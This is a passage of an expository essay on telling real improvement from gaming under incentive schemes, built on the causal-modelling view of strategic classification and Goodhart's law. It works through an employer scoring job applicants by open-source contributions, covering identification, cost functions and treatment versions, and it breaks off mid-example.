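# Rewarding real improvement rather than gaming: what a designer of incentives can and cannot learn about cause and effect

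## What separates improvement from gaming?

Schools, employers, lenders and insurers score people on things they can measure, and use the scores to award places, jobs, loans and lower premiums. People who know how the score works change what they do. An insurance customer who gets a discount for daily steps may take up walking and become healthier, which is improvement, or may tie the step counter to a dog, which is gaming because it raises the score without improving health. The insurer's records look the same either way. The difference is whether the change that raised the score also caused an improvement in what the score is meant to measure.

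The *designer* is whoever sets the reward and wants to raise some *outcome*, written Y, such as skill, health or loan repayment. The *agents* are the people or organisations the designer scores. Their *features* are the attributes the designer can measure, and the *scoring rule*, written f, is the published function that turns features into a score, a decision or a payment. A *proxy* is a measured quantity that stands in for an outcome.

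The running example comes from *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020). A software company filters job applicants with a rule that counts, among other things, their open-source contributions, meaning code they have written for projects that anyone may use and inspect. When applicants find this out, some polish their CVs and some start contributing more. The company wants skilled engineers, and in its records, engineers with more contributions tend to be more skilled. Does it now get better engineers?

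That depends on why the two rise together, and the company's records fit three explanations. Contributing may build skill, because programmers learn from fixing other people's code. Then the reward produces better engineers. Or perhaps skilled people simply contribute more, in which case the reward produces longer lists of contributions from the same engineers. Or a love of programming (or a lot of spare time) may lead people both to contribute and to become good. A common cause like this is called a *confounder*, and it makes two variables move together although neither affects the other.

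### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists ran into this problem with money. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England were estimating equations for how much money people and firms want to hold. One of them concluded that the equations explained the past well enough to be a useful guide for monetary policy. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, then had to re-examine that conclusion in the light of later experience. In 1971 the British authorities changed their approach to monetary management, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, first presented in 1975, called what followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Goodhart's law comes from this episode. It states that a regularity that statisticians have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

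Steele (1999), in *WHAT IS GOODHART'S LAW?*, explains that the law concerns real regularities rather than spurious correlations. Sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later because couples buy rings, marry and have children. If a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings, couples will marry without rings or have children without marrying. The regularity depended on people behaving as they did when nobody was interfering with ring sales.

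Steele compares the law with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, and finds the critique a little less gloomy. Lucas also held that relationships estimated under one policy are no basis for predicting the effects of another, but he thought analysts could address this by building people's likely reactions into the analysis. The causal definition of improvement takes this approach.

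Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes, and Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two discoveries as independent. According to Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure people face to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His examples include police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers did not record complaints until they had solved them, which made the figure inaccurate. Others offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, which distorted both the figure and the administration of justice.

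Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from Goodhart's remark through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular. The paper also cites formal work in which the law holds or fails depending on how likely extreme values are in the goal and in the gap between goal and proxy.

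The popular wording has a more basic limit for a designer, because it concerns only the measure. Suppose that contributing builds skill, and that under the new rule every applicant contributes a great deal. The count of contributions becomes a worse measure because it hardly distinguishes one applicant from another, yet the company has a better pool of engineers to choose from. So the fact that a measure has become worse is poor evidence of gaming.

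Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that go under the one name. Applied to the employer they look like this:

- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, so the applicants with the highest counts are less skilled, on average, than their counts suggest.
- **Extremal:** a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down far outside it, as when an employer who has only ever seen a few hundred contributions meets an applicant with fifty thousand.
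- **Causal:** the designer's own action breaks the link, as when the employer credits every former intern with fifty contributions and thereby makes none of them more skilled.
- **Adversarial:** agents with goals of their own break the link, as when applicants split one contribution into ten.

The regressional and extremal variants arise from selection alone. They affect whom the employer picks, and would cause problems even if no applicant had heard of the rule. The causal and adversarial variants are the ones that matter for improvement, because they concern what people do and what happens to them.

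Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for gaming that arises when a designer works through incentives. The name comes from a story, which they call supposed history, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The reward adds the designer's metric to the agent's own goals. The agent then looks for another cause of the metric, one the designer had ignored because it had never varied, and increases it. Before the employer counted contributions, for example, nobody had a reason to split one into ten. Because the habit of splitting had never varied, the employer could not have learned from the old data to watch for it.

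Writers disagree somewhat about how far Goodhart problems come down to causal error. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that a designer's action can break a relationship even when the designer understands it perfectly. A post by Mateusz, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, instead traces every Goodhart problem to a mistaken belief about what causes what. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant define it as the collapse of a correlation, while Mateusz defines it as a disappointing change in the target, together with the discovery that a different action would have been wiser. A designer who wants the target to rise should prefer Mateusz's definition, since a collapsed correlation does no harm in itself.

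*On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) argues that when a machine learning model learns from data without regard to their causal structure, its proxy ends up out of line with the true goal. The paper distinguishes three causal structures: the familiar confounder, a new structure called mirror confounding, and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each contains a goal, a proxy, the variables on which the model learns and, in some cases, hidden variables.

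### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

We need a way to write down causes to make this exact. Miller and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's *structural causal model*, a set of equations with one for each variable. Each equation states how its variable arises from its direct causes and from a term U, which stands for everything the modeller has left out. The sign := means that the right side of an equation produces the left side.

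Here are two such models of the employer's applicants, with invented numbers. X is an applicant's open-source contributions and Y is skill, both measured as deviations from the average applicant. The leftover terms are independent of one another and follow bell curves centred on zero.

*Skill comes first:* Y := U₁ and X := Y + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ each have variance 1.

*Practice comes first:* X := U₁ and Y := ½X + U₂, where U₁ has variance 2 and U₂ has variance ½.

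In both models, X has variance 2, Y has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. Since everything follows a bell curve, nothing else can differ, so the two models generate exactly the same data. An employer could not tell which model was true even with the records of a million applicants.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. If skill comes first, this removes the only connection between the two variables, so everyone has x contributions and the same skill as before. If practice comes first, the equation for Y still holds, and mean skill becomes ½x. An experiment that sets a feature at random estimates effects of this kind.

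A *counterfactual* concerns a particular person about whom we already know something. For example, suppose an applicant has X = 2 and Y = 1.5, and we want to know how skilled she would have been with X = 3. We first work out her leftover terms from what the employer has seen of her. If practice comes first, contributions account for 1 unit of her skill, so her U₂ must be 0.5. We then set X to 3 and compute Y again with the same leftover term, which gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If skill comes first, her skill stays at 1.5.

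We can use the models to answer three kinds of question: which things tend to occur together, what happens if somebody acts, and what would have happened to these people if things had been different. The answers can differ.

| Question | Skill comes first | Practice comes first |
|---|---|---|
| What is the mean skill of applicants seen with X = 3? | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| What would mean skill be if everyone had to have X = 3? | 0 | 1.5 |
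| How skilled would the applicant seen with X = 2 and Y = 1.5 have been at X = 3? | 1.5 | 2 |

The employer's data determine the first row but not the other two. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when every causal model that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives it the same value. Mean skill under do(X = 3) is not identified here, because two models fit equally well but give different values, 0 and 1.5. The employer needs a further assumption or a different kind of data, such as results from an experiment, because data on more applicants would not distinguish the two models.

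An employer may know something about a causal effect without knowing its exact size. Suppose the employer assumes that the equations are linear, that practice never lowers skill, and that any confounder pushes contributions and skill in the same direction. Then one more unit of X raises skill by between 0 and ½. The effect is *partially identified*, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow it to a range that more records of the same sort would not shrink. Experiments on applicants can narrow the range, but some causal quantities cannot be determined exactly even with unlimited observation and experiment.

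Among real programmers, skill presumably leads to contributions and contributions lead to more skill. Miller and colleagues exclude loops from their models, so a modeller who believes this one exists has to separate the variables by time, such as skill this year, contributions over the winter and skill next year.

### A definition of improvement

A causal model gives the effect of a change on the outcome. It is silent on which change the agents will make, and for that the designer needs a second model. Miller and colleagues use the standard one in the field. An agent with features x can take an action a, which moves the features to x + a and carries a cost c(a; x). The agent picks the action with the largest value of

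f(x + a) − c(a; x),

the score net of the cost. This is the *best response*, and Δ(x, f) stands for the features that the agent ends up with. If the employer's score is simply the number of contributions, f(x) = x, and adding a of them costs a²/2, then the net gain from adding them is a − a²/2, which is greatest at a = 1. Every applicant adds one unit.

Improvement is then the mean outcome after the agents have responded, minus the mean outcome before:

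I(f) = E[Y after X moves to Δ(X, f)] − E[Y].

E stands for the average over the population. In the example, I(f) is 0 if skill comes first and ½ if practice does. The rule, the applicants' records and their behaviour are the same in both cases, but the employer gains no skill in the first and an average of half a unit per applicant in the second.

I(f) compares the same applicants with and without their response to the rule, keeping the leftover terms fixed. Only one of these two cases ever happens, which is enough to make I(f) a counterfactual. The words "before" and "after" can mislead here because they suggest a comparison between two dates. Skill might rise from one year to the next because universities taught better, and a comparison of the two years would credit the rule with that rise.

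Agents also decide what to do based on the features they already have. An applicant with two contributions may add twenty, while one with two hundred adds none. The designer needs to know what skill level people who would otherwise have stopped at two contributions reach when they make twenty-two. People who had twenty-two all along are a poor guide, since they got there for their own reasons. The average over everyone under do(X = 22) is also a poor guide, because it mixes beginners with veterans who have nothing more to learn from contributing. Miller and colleagues therefore condition on the features each agent started with before intervening in the model.

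I(f) closely resembles what medical researchers call the *effect of treatment on the treated*, which is the difference between how patients fared after taking a drug and how the same patients would have fared without it. In Miller and colleagues' analogy, the treatment is exposure to the scoring rule. Every applicant in their model is exposed and adapts, so I(f) is the rule's mean effect on the applicants exposed to it.

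Much earlier work did without this apparatus and assumed a function that maps an agent's features directly to the agent's true quality. Miller and colleagues point out that this is itself a causal model, and the strongest one possible, in which the features cause the outcome and nothing else affects it. If the function rises with contributions, an applicant who adds contributions becomes more skilled by assumption, and the employer no longer has to tell improvement from gaming.

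The paper's labels are less precise than I(f) itself. They classify a rule as incentivising improvement if I(f) is above zero, and as incentivising gaming otherwise. Elsewhere the paper uses "gaming" more narrowly, for a response that changes the score but not the outcome. The formal label also covers a rule that gives everybody the same score, to which nobody responds, and a rule that does damage. If applicants drop a hard algorithms course to make time for trivial contributions, their skill falls and I(f) is negative, but the label is still "gaming". These situations are very different for the employer. When I(f) is zero, the company gets nothing for what it spends on the incentive, but when I(f) is negative, it would do better to stop counting contributions altogether.

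The size and sign of I(f) are thus more informative than the label, but they are still incomplete. I(f) is an average, so a rule can count as an improvement even if it makes a third of the applicants worse. Miller and colleagues also define I(f; x), a version for agents who start with given features x, which would reveal some of this. I(f) also excludes the burden on agents, so it is positive even for a rule that takes up every applicant's weekends for a tiny gain in skill.

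Finding a rule with a positive I(f) is harder than defining one. Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for finding such rules also solves a causal discovery problem.

### Gaming as an accusation

In ordinary speech, we blame people when we say they gamed a system and praise them when we say they improved. The causal definition implies neither blame nor praise. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the two senses get mixed up, and that "good" and "bad" in these discussions usually mean good and bad for whoever operates the system.

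The definition does not always match our judgments of blame. Suppose a programmer who has written excellent code in private for years hears about the employer's rule and publishes all of it. Her score rises and her skill does not, so by the definition this is gaming, even though she has deceived nobody and the employer now has a truer picture of her. Another applicant becomes a much better engineer by studying source code that he stole from his last firm, and by the definition this is improvement.

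Two studies that Miller and colleagues discuss address the moral side directly. Malte Ziewitz (2019) examined search engine optimisation, the practice of adjusting web pages to rank higher in search results, as a case of how people come to see some adaptations as ethical and others as unethical. Jenna Burrell and co-authors (2019) were more favourable to the agents. They argued that gaming can give people some control over a rule that decides about them, and that this control can be legitimate whether or not it improves anything. An applicant who cares for a sick parent and has no free evenings for unpaid coding may pad her record because the count treats her unfairly. I(f) measures the padding's effect on her skill, which is probably nothing, and not whether the padding was wrong.

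## Why does designing a good incentive require knowing what causes what?

Suppose contributions (X) and skill (Y) both follow bell curves, and the employer rescales its records so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. One unit of X is then one standard deviation, perhaps forty contributions. The employer finds a correlation of 0.6 between X and Y. If contributions cause skill, the equation for skill is Y := 0.6X + 0.8U, where the leftover term U also has variance 1, and an applicant who adds one unit of contributions gains 0.6 units of skill. If skill causes contributions, the equation for contributions is X := 0.6Y + 0.8U, and the same applicant gains no skill. Like the earlier pair of models, these two produce the same records.

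This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get a good scoring rule from the records alone. Suppose a program takes in the records and a description of how much effort it takes applicants to contribute more, then returns either a rule that will raise average skill or a message that no such rule exists. If contributions cause skill, rewarding contributions will raise skill, so the program should return a rule. If skill causes contributions, and applicants can change only their contributions, no rule will raise skill, so the program should return the message. But it receives the same inputs in both cases, so it can't get both right.

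A designer therefore needs something besides the records. Early theory supplied it by assumption, usually without calling the assumption causal.

### The assumption inside the early models

*Strategic classification* is the study of scoring rules for people who can change their features once they know the rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that students do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books to decide whom to admit, but books are cheap, and parents could fill an attic with unread ones. Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule f, and a Contestant, who then changes his features from x to Δ(x) at some cost. A function h gives each person's true class, and the Jury wants to maximise

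P[h(x) = f(Δ(x))].

The decision f depends on the altered features, but the truth h depends on the original ones, so the Contestant's true class stays the same whatever he does. That is right if parents buy books that go unread, but wrong if they read the books to their children, a case the formula cannot represent.

Treating every change as gaming isn't quite accurate even for spam, where the assumption looks safe. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. If a spammer deletes a link to malware, the message becomes less harmful, but the method's formula still counts accepting it as an error.

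Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, also judge candidates on their original features. Their example is preparation courses for the SAT, an American college admission test. They mention that the courses teach some of what is tested, but assume they do nothing for a student's real readiness for college.

An example from Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, shows how much a good incentive depends on what causes what. Each person has a number from 1 to 100 and is qualified if it is at least 50. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's utility and each point climbed subtracts a third, so people will climb one or two points to get accepted, but not three. Braverman and Garg assume that climbing doesn't change whether anyone is qualified. A threshold of 52 then accepts all the qualified people and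 no one else, because people at 50 and 51 climb to it and people at 49 or below don't.

The best rule changes if we suppose instead that having a higher number makes a person qualified, even if the numbers, the costs and the function h stay the same. A threshold of 52 still produces no mistakes, but it makes people at 50 and 51 raise their numbers needlessly, and nobody becomes qualified as a result. A threshold of 50 is much better because people at 48 and 49 raise their numbers to 50 and become qualified. Under Braverman and Garg's assumption, the same threshold would accept those people even though they remained unqualified.

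In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) assume that people can change their true quality by changing their features, which is the opposite of what Hardt and colleagues assume. They point out that students who come to understand the core material better are better qualified, so a designer should encourage some changes rather than suppress them all. In their model, a known function determines a person's true quality from their features after they have changed. The designer sees only some of those features and wants to maximize average quality.

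When quality is a weighted sum of features and the score must also be a weighted sum, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the best score uses the true weights projected onto what the designer can see. In the simplest case, where each feature is either visible or hidden, this means keeping the true weights on the visible features and dropping the rest. If a contribution adds 0.6 to skill and a coding course adds 0.3, the employer should give contributions twice the weight of courses. The employer doesn't need to know how contributions and courses are distributed among applicants. But the result assumes the employer already knows whether a contribution adds 0.6 or nothing, which is the difficulty in the opening example.

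Miller and colleagues are referring to all these papers when they call a "qualification function" the strongest possible causal model. The description fits Haghtalab and colleagues well. It needs some adjustment for the others, because applying the function only to people's original features implies that their later changes have no effect on their qualification, which is also a strong causal claim, but the opposite one.

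Other papers make the causal claim implicitly, through a conditional probability. In *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues (2019) look for decision rules that encourage useful effort. One of their examples is a law firm that favours applicants with more internships. They acknowledge that the relationship between features and outcome can change once people respond, but assume "for simplicity" that it does not. Under this assumption, a student who takes two extra internships to impress the firm performs exactly as well as students who would have taken them anyway. In the opening example, the same assumption implies that contributions cause skill, because applicants who raise their contributions by one unit take on the average skill of those already at that level.

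Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, assume the designer has a different sort of causal knowledge. In their example, a student can study, which raises both the test mark and the homework mark, or cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees only the marks, but she knows how each kind of effort affects them and that studying is the kind she wants. If the student can get better marks by moving effort from studying to cheating and copying, no sensible grading scheme will make the student study. Otherwise, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, a weighted sum of the two marks is enough. Because this result relies on the teacher knowing what each kind of effort does, it doesn't help a teacher who is unsure whether a new kind of exercise teaches anything.

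Recent work still follows the older convention of assuming a ground-truth function of the features. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) starts from such a function, then distinguishes work that holds each person's outcome fixed from work in which some features cause the outcome and others are only proxies for it. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) studies agents who can really improve, but it also uses one fixed function to label every point.

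### The good incentives problem

All of these models assume some causal knowledge, so they don't show whether a designer could manage without it. Miller and colleagues address this by defining the *good incentives problem*. The designer receives the joint distribution of features and outcome, which is everything they could learn from unlimited records, and a cost function, which determines how agents will respond. The designer must then return a scoring rule f with I(f) > 0, meaning that agents' responses to it raise the average outcome, or return "Fail" if no such rule exists.

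Any improvement, however small, meets this requirement, whereas Haghtalab and colleagues look for the largest. Agents also don't have to respond perfectly, as long as each one secures some fixed fraction ε of the best net gain available to her.

A *solver* is a procedure that always gets this right. Miller and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 shows that anyone with a solver could use it to find out what causes what. The theorem concerns a *causal graph*, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. It assumes the designer already knows the graph's *skeleton*, which is the graph without the arrowheads. For example, the designer knows that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which affects the other. The theorem also assumes that the graph has no loops, that no two variables share an unmeasured cause, and that every variable stays within a finite range.

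We must also assume that whenever V directly causes W, some change to V raises the average of W. This change may differ from one agent to another, depending on the agent's other features.

### How one answer reveals the direction of an arrow

We can find the direction of the link between contributions and skill by giving the solver a specially constructed problem. In this problem, skill is the outcome, changing contributions costs nothing, and changing anything else costs more than the highest possible score. Scores can't exceed B, the largest value that any variable takes, and Miller and colleagues set the cost at 2B. Agents will then change either their contributions or nothing.

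Suppose the arrow runs from skill to contributions. Contributions then can't affect skill, even indirectly, because that would create a loop. So no rule can raise skill in this problem, and the solver has to return Fail.

Suppose instead that the arrow runs from contributions to skill. By assumption, some change in contributions raises average skill, and a crude scoring rule can get agents to make that change. The rule sets a target number of contributions for each applicant based on that change, then gives a score of 1 to those who hit it exactly and 0 to everyone else. Hitting the target takes no effort and any other action yields zero or less, so even an agent content with a hundredth of the best available gain has to hit it. A rule that raises skill therefore exists, and the solver cannot return Fail. It may return a quite different rule, but the designer only needs to check whether the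 answer was Fail.

The rule is harder to design if the target depends on where the applicant started. Suppose the useful change is to have one more contribution than she had before. A rule that compares her current count with that same count plus one will never reward her, because the target rises whenever her count does. Miller and colleagues solve this by adding a duplicate of the contributions feature that is too hard to alter. The rule calculates the target from the duplicate and compares it with the real count.

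The duplicate's equation makes it an effect of contributions, so a change in contributions should also change the duplicate, and the target would move after all. The proof works because its agents calculate their scores as if every feature they leave alone stays the same. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, observe that earlier models made this assumption about agents generally, whereas their own agents account for how each change affects other features. The problem goes away if we treat the duplicate as a dated record, such as last year's count, which the applicant can't change this year.

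One call to the solver settles one link. A graph with ten links takes ten calls, after which every arrow has its direction.

### When a cause can't raise the average

The proof assumes that some change in a cause improves its effect. Miller and colleagues show that this holds for a large family called *additive-noise models*, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus an independent noise term.

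Suppose there are only two variables and X causes Y, so that Y := g(X) + U, where U is noise independent of X. The function g can't be flat, because X and Y would then be independent and there would be no causal link whose direction we needed to find. So g is higher at some values of X than at others, and moving everyone to the value where g is highest raises the average of Y.

Suppose low, medium and high numbers of contributions are equally common and add 0, 2 and 1 to skill. The average is 1. Moving everyone to medium raises it to 2, although moving everyone to high would leave it at 1. The assumption requires that some change helps, which is much weaker than requiring that more is better. (With more variables the best change can vary between agents. The full proof finds it from the leftover terms, which in an additive-noise model follow from the observed features.)

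Miller and colleagues also give a case where the assumption fails. Let Y = eX, where e is independent of X and averages zero. Suppose X is an applicant's number of contributions and Y is her skill as a programmer. Practice strengthens whatever habits she has, and half the applicants have good habits (e = 1) while the other half have bad ones (e = −1). At three contributions, skill is 3 for the first half and −3 for the second. At ten, it is 10 or −10. Contributions affect skill, but average skill is zero at every level of contributions, and the employer can't tell from an applicant's contributions which half she belongs to. No rule based on contributions raises average skill, so the solver correctly returns Fail. It would be wrong to infer from this result that skill causes contributions.

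A version of the theorem still covers the links for which the assumption holds, so the damage is limited. The example also shows a consequence of defining improvement as an average. An employer who hires only from the top would be glad if everyone contributed more, because the best applicants would get better.

### Cost functions with the answer built in

The designer in the good incentives problem also receives a cost function, which can itself contain causal knowledge. Several papers assume that a change costs more the more it would raise the outcome, and that changes that lower the outcome are free. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls such cost functions *outcome-monotonic* and gives the intuition that paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt.

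Milli and colleagues define these costs through the share of good outcomes among people observed with given features. An employer could calculate that share from its records without any causal knowledge, but it may describe the real costs poorly. If skilled people contribute more, then most people observed with high contribution counts are skilled, so the definition assigns a high cost to reaching a high count, even if a script can generate contributions in an afternoon.

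Outcome-monotonic costs don't fit one of Milli and colleagues' own examples, the number of likes on a social network page, which they say may predict well but is easy to game. Under such costs, any two changes that lead to the same likelihood of a good outcome must cost the same, so faking likes can't be easier than making a better page. Hu and colleagues have a different objection, that a student can't freely obtain a higher SAT score by accepting a worse record of extracurricular activities.

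Miller and colleagues restate the definition in causal terms. They use the expected outcome for a particular agent after she makes a change, instead of the outcome among people observed with certain features. A change is free exactly when it doesn't raise her expected outcome, and one change costs at least as much as another exactly when it leads to an expected outcome at least as high.

Anyone who has such a function can read causal effects from it. Miller and colleagues consider a model with n features that cause the outcome and m that do not. The outcome is a weighted sum of its causes plus a leftover term. Starting from an agent whose features are all zero, they look up the cost of raising each feature by one and the cost of lowering it by one, for a total of 2(n + m) queries. The following example applies this to the employer, with invented effects and n = 2, m = 1.

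| Feature | Effect of one more on skill | Cost of one more | Cost of one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source contributions | +0.6 | above zero | zero |
| Hours of overtime | −0.2 | zero | above zero |
| Letters of recommendation | none | zero | zero |

Six queries show which features are causes and whether each helps or harms. Comparing the costs would also rank the helpful features, since the costlier change improves skill more.

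These costs are unrealistic for applicants. Overtime is free because it lowers skill, and letters of recommendation are free because they don't affect it. Real costs aren't tied to the outcome in this way. An employer can learn them without causal knowledge, for example by asking applicants how many evenings a contribution takes, even if it doesn't know whether the contribution teaches them anything. But it can't guarantee that the costs it describes are outcome-monotonic unless it already knows which changes raise the outcome.

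Miller and colleagues also prove a general version of this. For each link in the skeleton, they treat one variable as the outcome and let agents change only the other. An outcome-monotonic cost function is then zero everywhere exactly when the arrow points from the outcome to the other variable, so one such function per link is enough to determine the direction of every arrow in the graph. This result relies on the same assumption about causes that can improve their effects.

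### How far the theorem reaches

Later papers tend to cite the result in strong terms. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) credits Miller and colleagues with showing that incentivising improvement "requires learning causal features". Yan and colleagues write that finding the best rule for improvement is "tantamount to discovering the exact causal graph".

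Miller and colleagues make the weaker claim that attempts to design incentives without some sort of causal reasoning are *unlikely* to succeed. They write that their results are "not hardness results per se", because the only obstacles to causal modelling are the familiar limits on what data can identify.

An employer could start paying for contributions on a hunch and end up with better engineers. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it concerns a procedure that answers correctly every time, including when the correct answer is Fail. The Fail case matters because the employer in the opening example could choose to pay for contributions without knowing the direction of causation. It would gain 0.6 units of skill per unit of contributions if contributions cause skill, and nothing if skill causes contributions. It needs to know the direction to judge whether the rule is worth the money.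 If extra contributions might harm skill, as they could with a confounder, it needs to know at least the sign of the effect before it starts.

The problems used in the proof are also unlike any that an employer has. Each one makes all changes but one prohibitively difficult, and some have an outcome that nobody wants to raise. To find out whether employment history affects contributions or the reverse, for instance, the proof has to treat one of the two as the outcome. A real employer has one outcome and must take as given how hard each change is for its applicants. If it finds a rule that works, and applicants responded by both contributing more and taking a course, the employer knows that at least one of these raised skill, but not which. It has also learned nothing about employment history. Recovering the full causal graph requires a solver that can handle every one of the artificial problems.

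I would put more weight on the theorem's background assumptions than its citations usually do.

The theorem's assumptions exclude hidden common causes, which an employer has most reason to fear. If a confounder such as a love of programming affects both contributions and skill, a Fail no longer means that skill causes contributions. The theorem also requires variables to stay within a finite range, which excludes the bell-curve pair from the opening example. The argument about that pair proves less than the theorem, but it still holds, with or without hidden common causes, because it needs only two models that fit the same records and call for different answers.

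Records are sometimes enough to show what causes what. Yan and colleagues point to research that recovers the exact causal graph from observational data by making stronger assumptions about the form of the equations and of the noise. An employer willing to make those assumptions might learn which variable causes the other without running an experiment. It would still be doing causal inference, but it would rely on the assumptions for what the records don't show.

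Yan and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a designer can succeed without knowing the full causal graph. When agents' costs are linear, a designer may be unable to identify the graph even by publishing a series of rules and watching how people respond. Their algorithm still finds the rules with the best available trade-offs between accurate prediction and improvement. Miller and colleagues themselves describe a rule that produces improvement while rewarding only an effect of the outcome, so a rule can succeed without including any feature that causes the outcome.

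The employer needs to know how the changes its applicants would actually make affect their skill. Whether a computer science degree leads people to contribute more, for example, matters only if the scoring rule changes who takes the degree, or if the employer needs the answer to work out how contributions affect skill.

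## Why can experiments on a feature fail to predict what a reward for it will do?

Suppose the employer runs an experiment to find out whether contributing builds skill. It recruits a few hundred programmers and has a randomly chosen half fix real bugs in open-source projects until each has added one unit to their contributions. Then it tests everybody and finds that the bug-fixers are half a unit more skilled than the others. Because the employer chose the bug-fixers at random, a love of programming can't explain the difference. In a *feature experiment* like this one, the employer sets a feature at random and observes the outcome.

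A reward that raises contributions by one unit will not necessarily raise skill by half a unit, because in the experiment the employer decided how people would raise their counts, while under a reward the applicants decide. They can raise their counts by fixing bugs, which is practice that builds skill, or by padding their records with spelling corrections made one at a time, which doesn't build skill.

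### Two worlds with the same experiments

An applicant adds p contributions by practising and g by padding, which raises her count by p + g and her skill by ½p. Before the employer announces its rule, people practise as much as they enjoy and nobody pads. The rule then gives one point for each extra contribution. The two worlds below differ only in how much effort the extra contributions take.

| | Padding is hard | Padding is easy |
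|---|---|---|
| Cost of practising | p²/2 | 2p |
| Cost of padding | 2g | g²/2 |
| Applicants' response | practise one unit | pad by one unit |
| Rise in contributions | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in skill | ½ | 0 |

Where padding is hard, each unit of it takes effort worth 2 and earns a reward of 1, so nobody pads. Applicants practise until the effort of practising a little more would equal the reward for it, which happens at p = 1. Where padding is easy, the effort needed for padding and for practice is swapped, so applicants pad by the same amount and don't practise.

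The employer's old records are the same in both worlds, because the worlds differ in how hard it is to make changes that nobody had a reason to make before the reward. The experiment also gives the same result in both, because its participants fixed bugs when the employer asked them to. If the employer ran a second experiment and asked people to pad, it would find no effect on skill in either world. It would then know exactly how practice and padding affect skill, but still wouldn't know whether the reward will produce better engineers. Watching the count after the rule takes effect wouldn't help either, since contributions rise by one unit in both worlds.

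The notation do(X = 3) doesn't show this problem, because it sets an applicant's contributions to 3 without specifying how she reached that number. To represent padding, we have to split X into two variables, so that X := P + G and Y := ½P + U, where P is practice and G is padding. Improvement then has a definite value again, because we now describe a response to the rule by how it changes P and G, not just X.

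Economists call choices like P and G *hidden actions* because the designer sees only their combined result. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that an evaluator who could see where people put their effort could reward the desired actions directly.

### Versions of a treatment

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with treatments that come in several forms. To speak of *the* effect of a treatment on a patient, they usually assume that it works the same way however the patient came to receive it. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes what happens when this assumption fails. The treatment then has several *versions*, each of which may affect the same person differently, so she has no single outcome under "treatment".

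*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Mothers who start vary in whether they continue for at least three months and whether they use only breast milk. If a programme got every mother to start, the mix of durations and methods could change, and the babies' weight at three months might differ from that of babies whose mothers had chosen to start. The error is using data on people who chose a treatment to predict what happens when someone else sets it. The employer makes the reverse error, using data on contributions it set to predict the effect of contributions that applicants choose.

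A school can also raise its test scores in many ways. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want the first three. A study that randomly assigned pupils to extra teaching would measure the effect of one kind, but a school under pressure to raise its scores might use any of the seven.

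The second part of the usual assumption about treatments is that the effect on one person doesn't depend on how many others get the treatment. That can also fail for the employer. A few hundred programmers in an experiment will find plenty of suitable bugs, and experienced maintainers will have time to comment on their work. If every applicant in the country looks for bugs, the instructive ones may run out and too few maintainers may have time to comment. Even honest practice would then teach less than it did in the experiment.

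Differences between versions of a treatment matter less when the designer looks back at a rule already in force. Donated livers, for example, differ in quality, so "a transplant" isn't one treatment. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* notes that an earlier method avoided this problem by estimating the benefit only among patients who had received a transplant. Their survival with the livers they got was on record. Since not having a transplant has only one version, the method only had to estimate how long they would have lived under that one alternative.

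Improvement is also an effect on the people who were exposed to the rule. So an employer that has already run its rule, and can measure skill, needs to estimate how skilled the same applicants would have been without the rule. It doesn't need to know who practised and who padded. An employer that is still deciding whether to introduce the rule must predict the mix of practice and padding.

### One causal model, three cost functions

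In the example of practice and padding, one feature covers two actions. But a designer can also go wrong when every feature has a single meaning and the designer knows the whole causal model. Miller and colleagues give an example with three variables. Suppose X is practice, Y is skill and Z is an applicant's score on a coding test, with

X := U₁, Y := X + U₂ and Z := Y + U₃,

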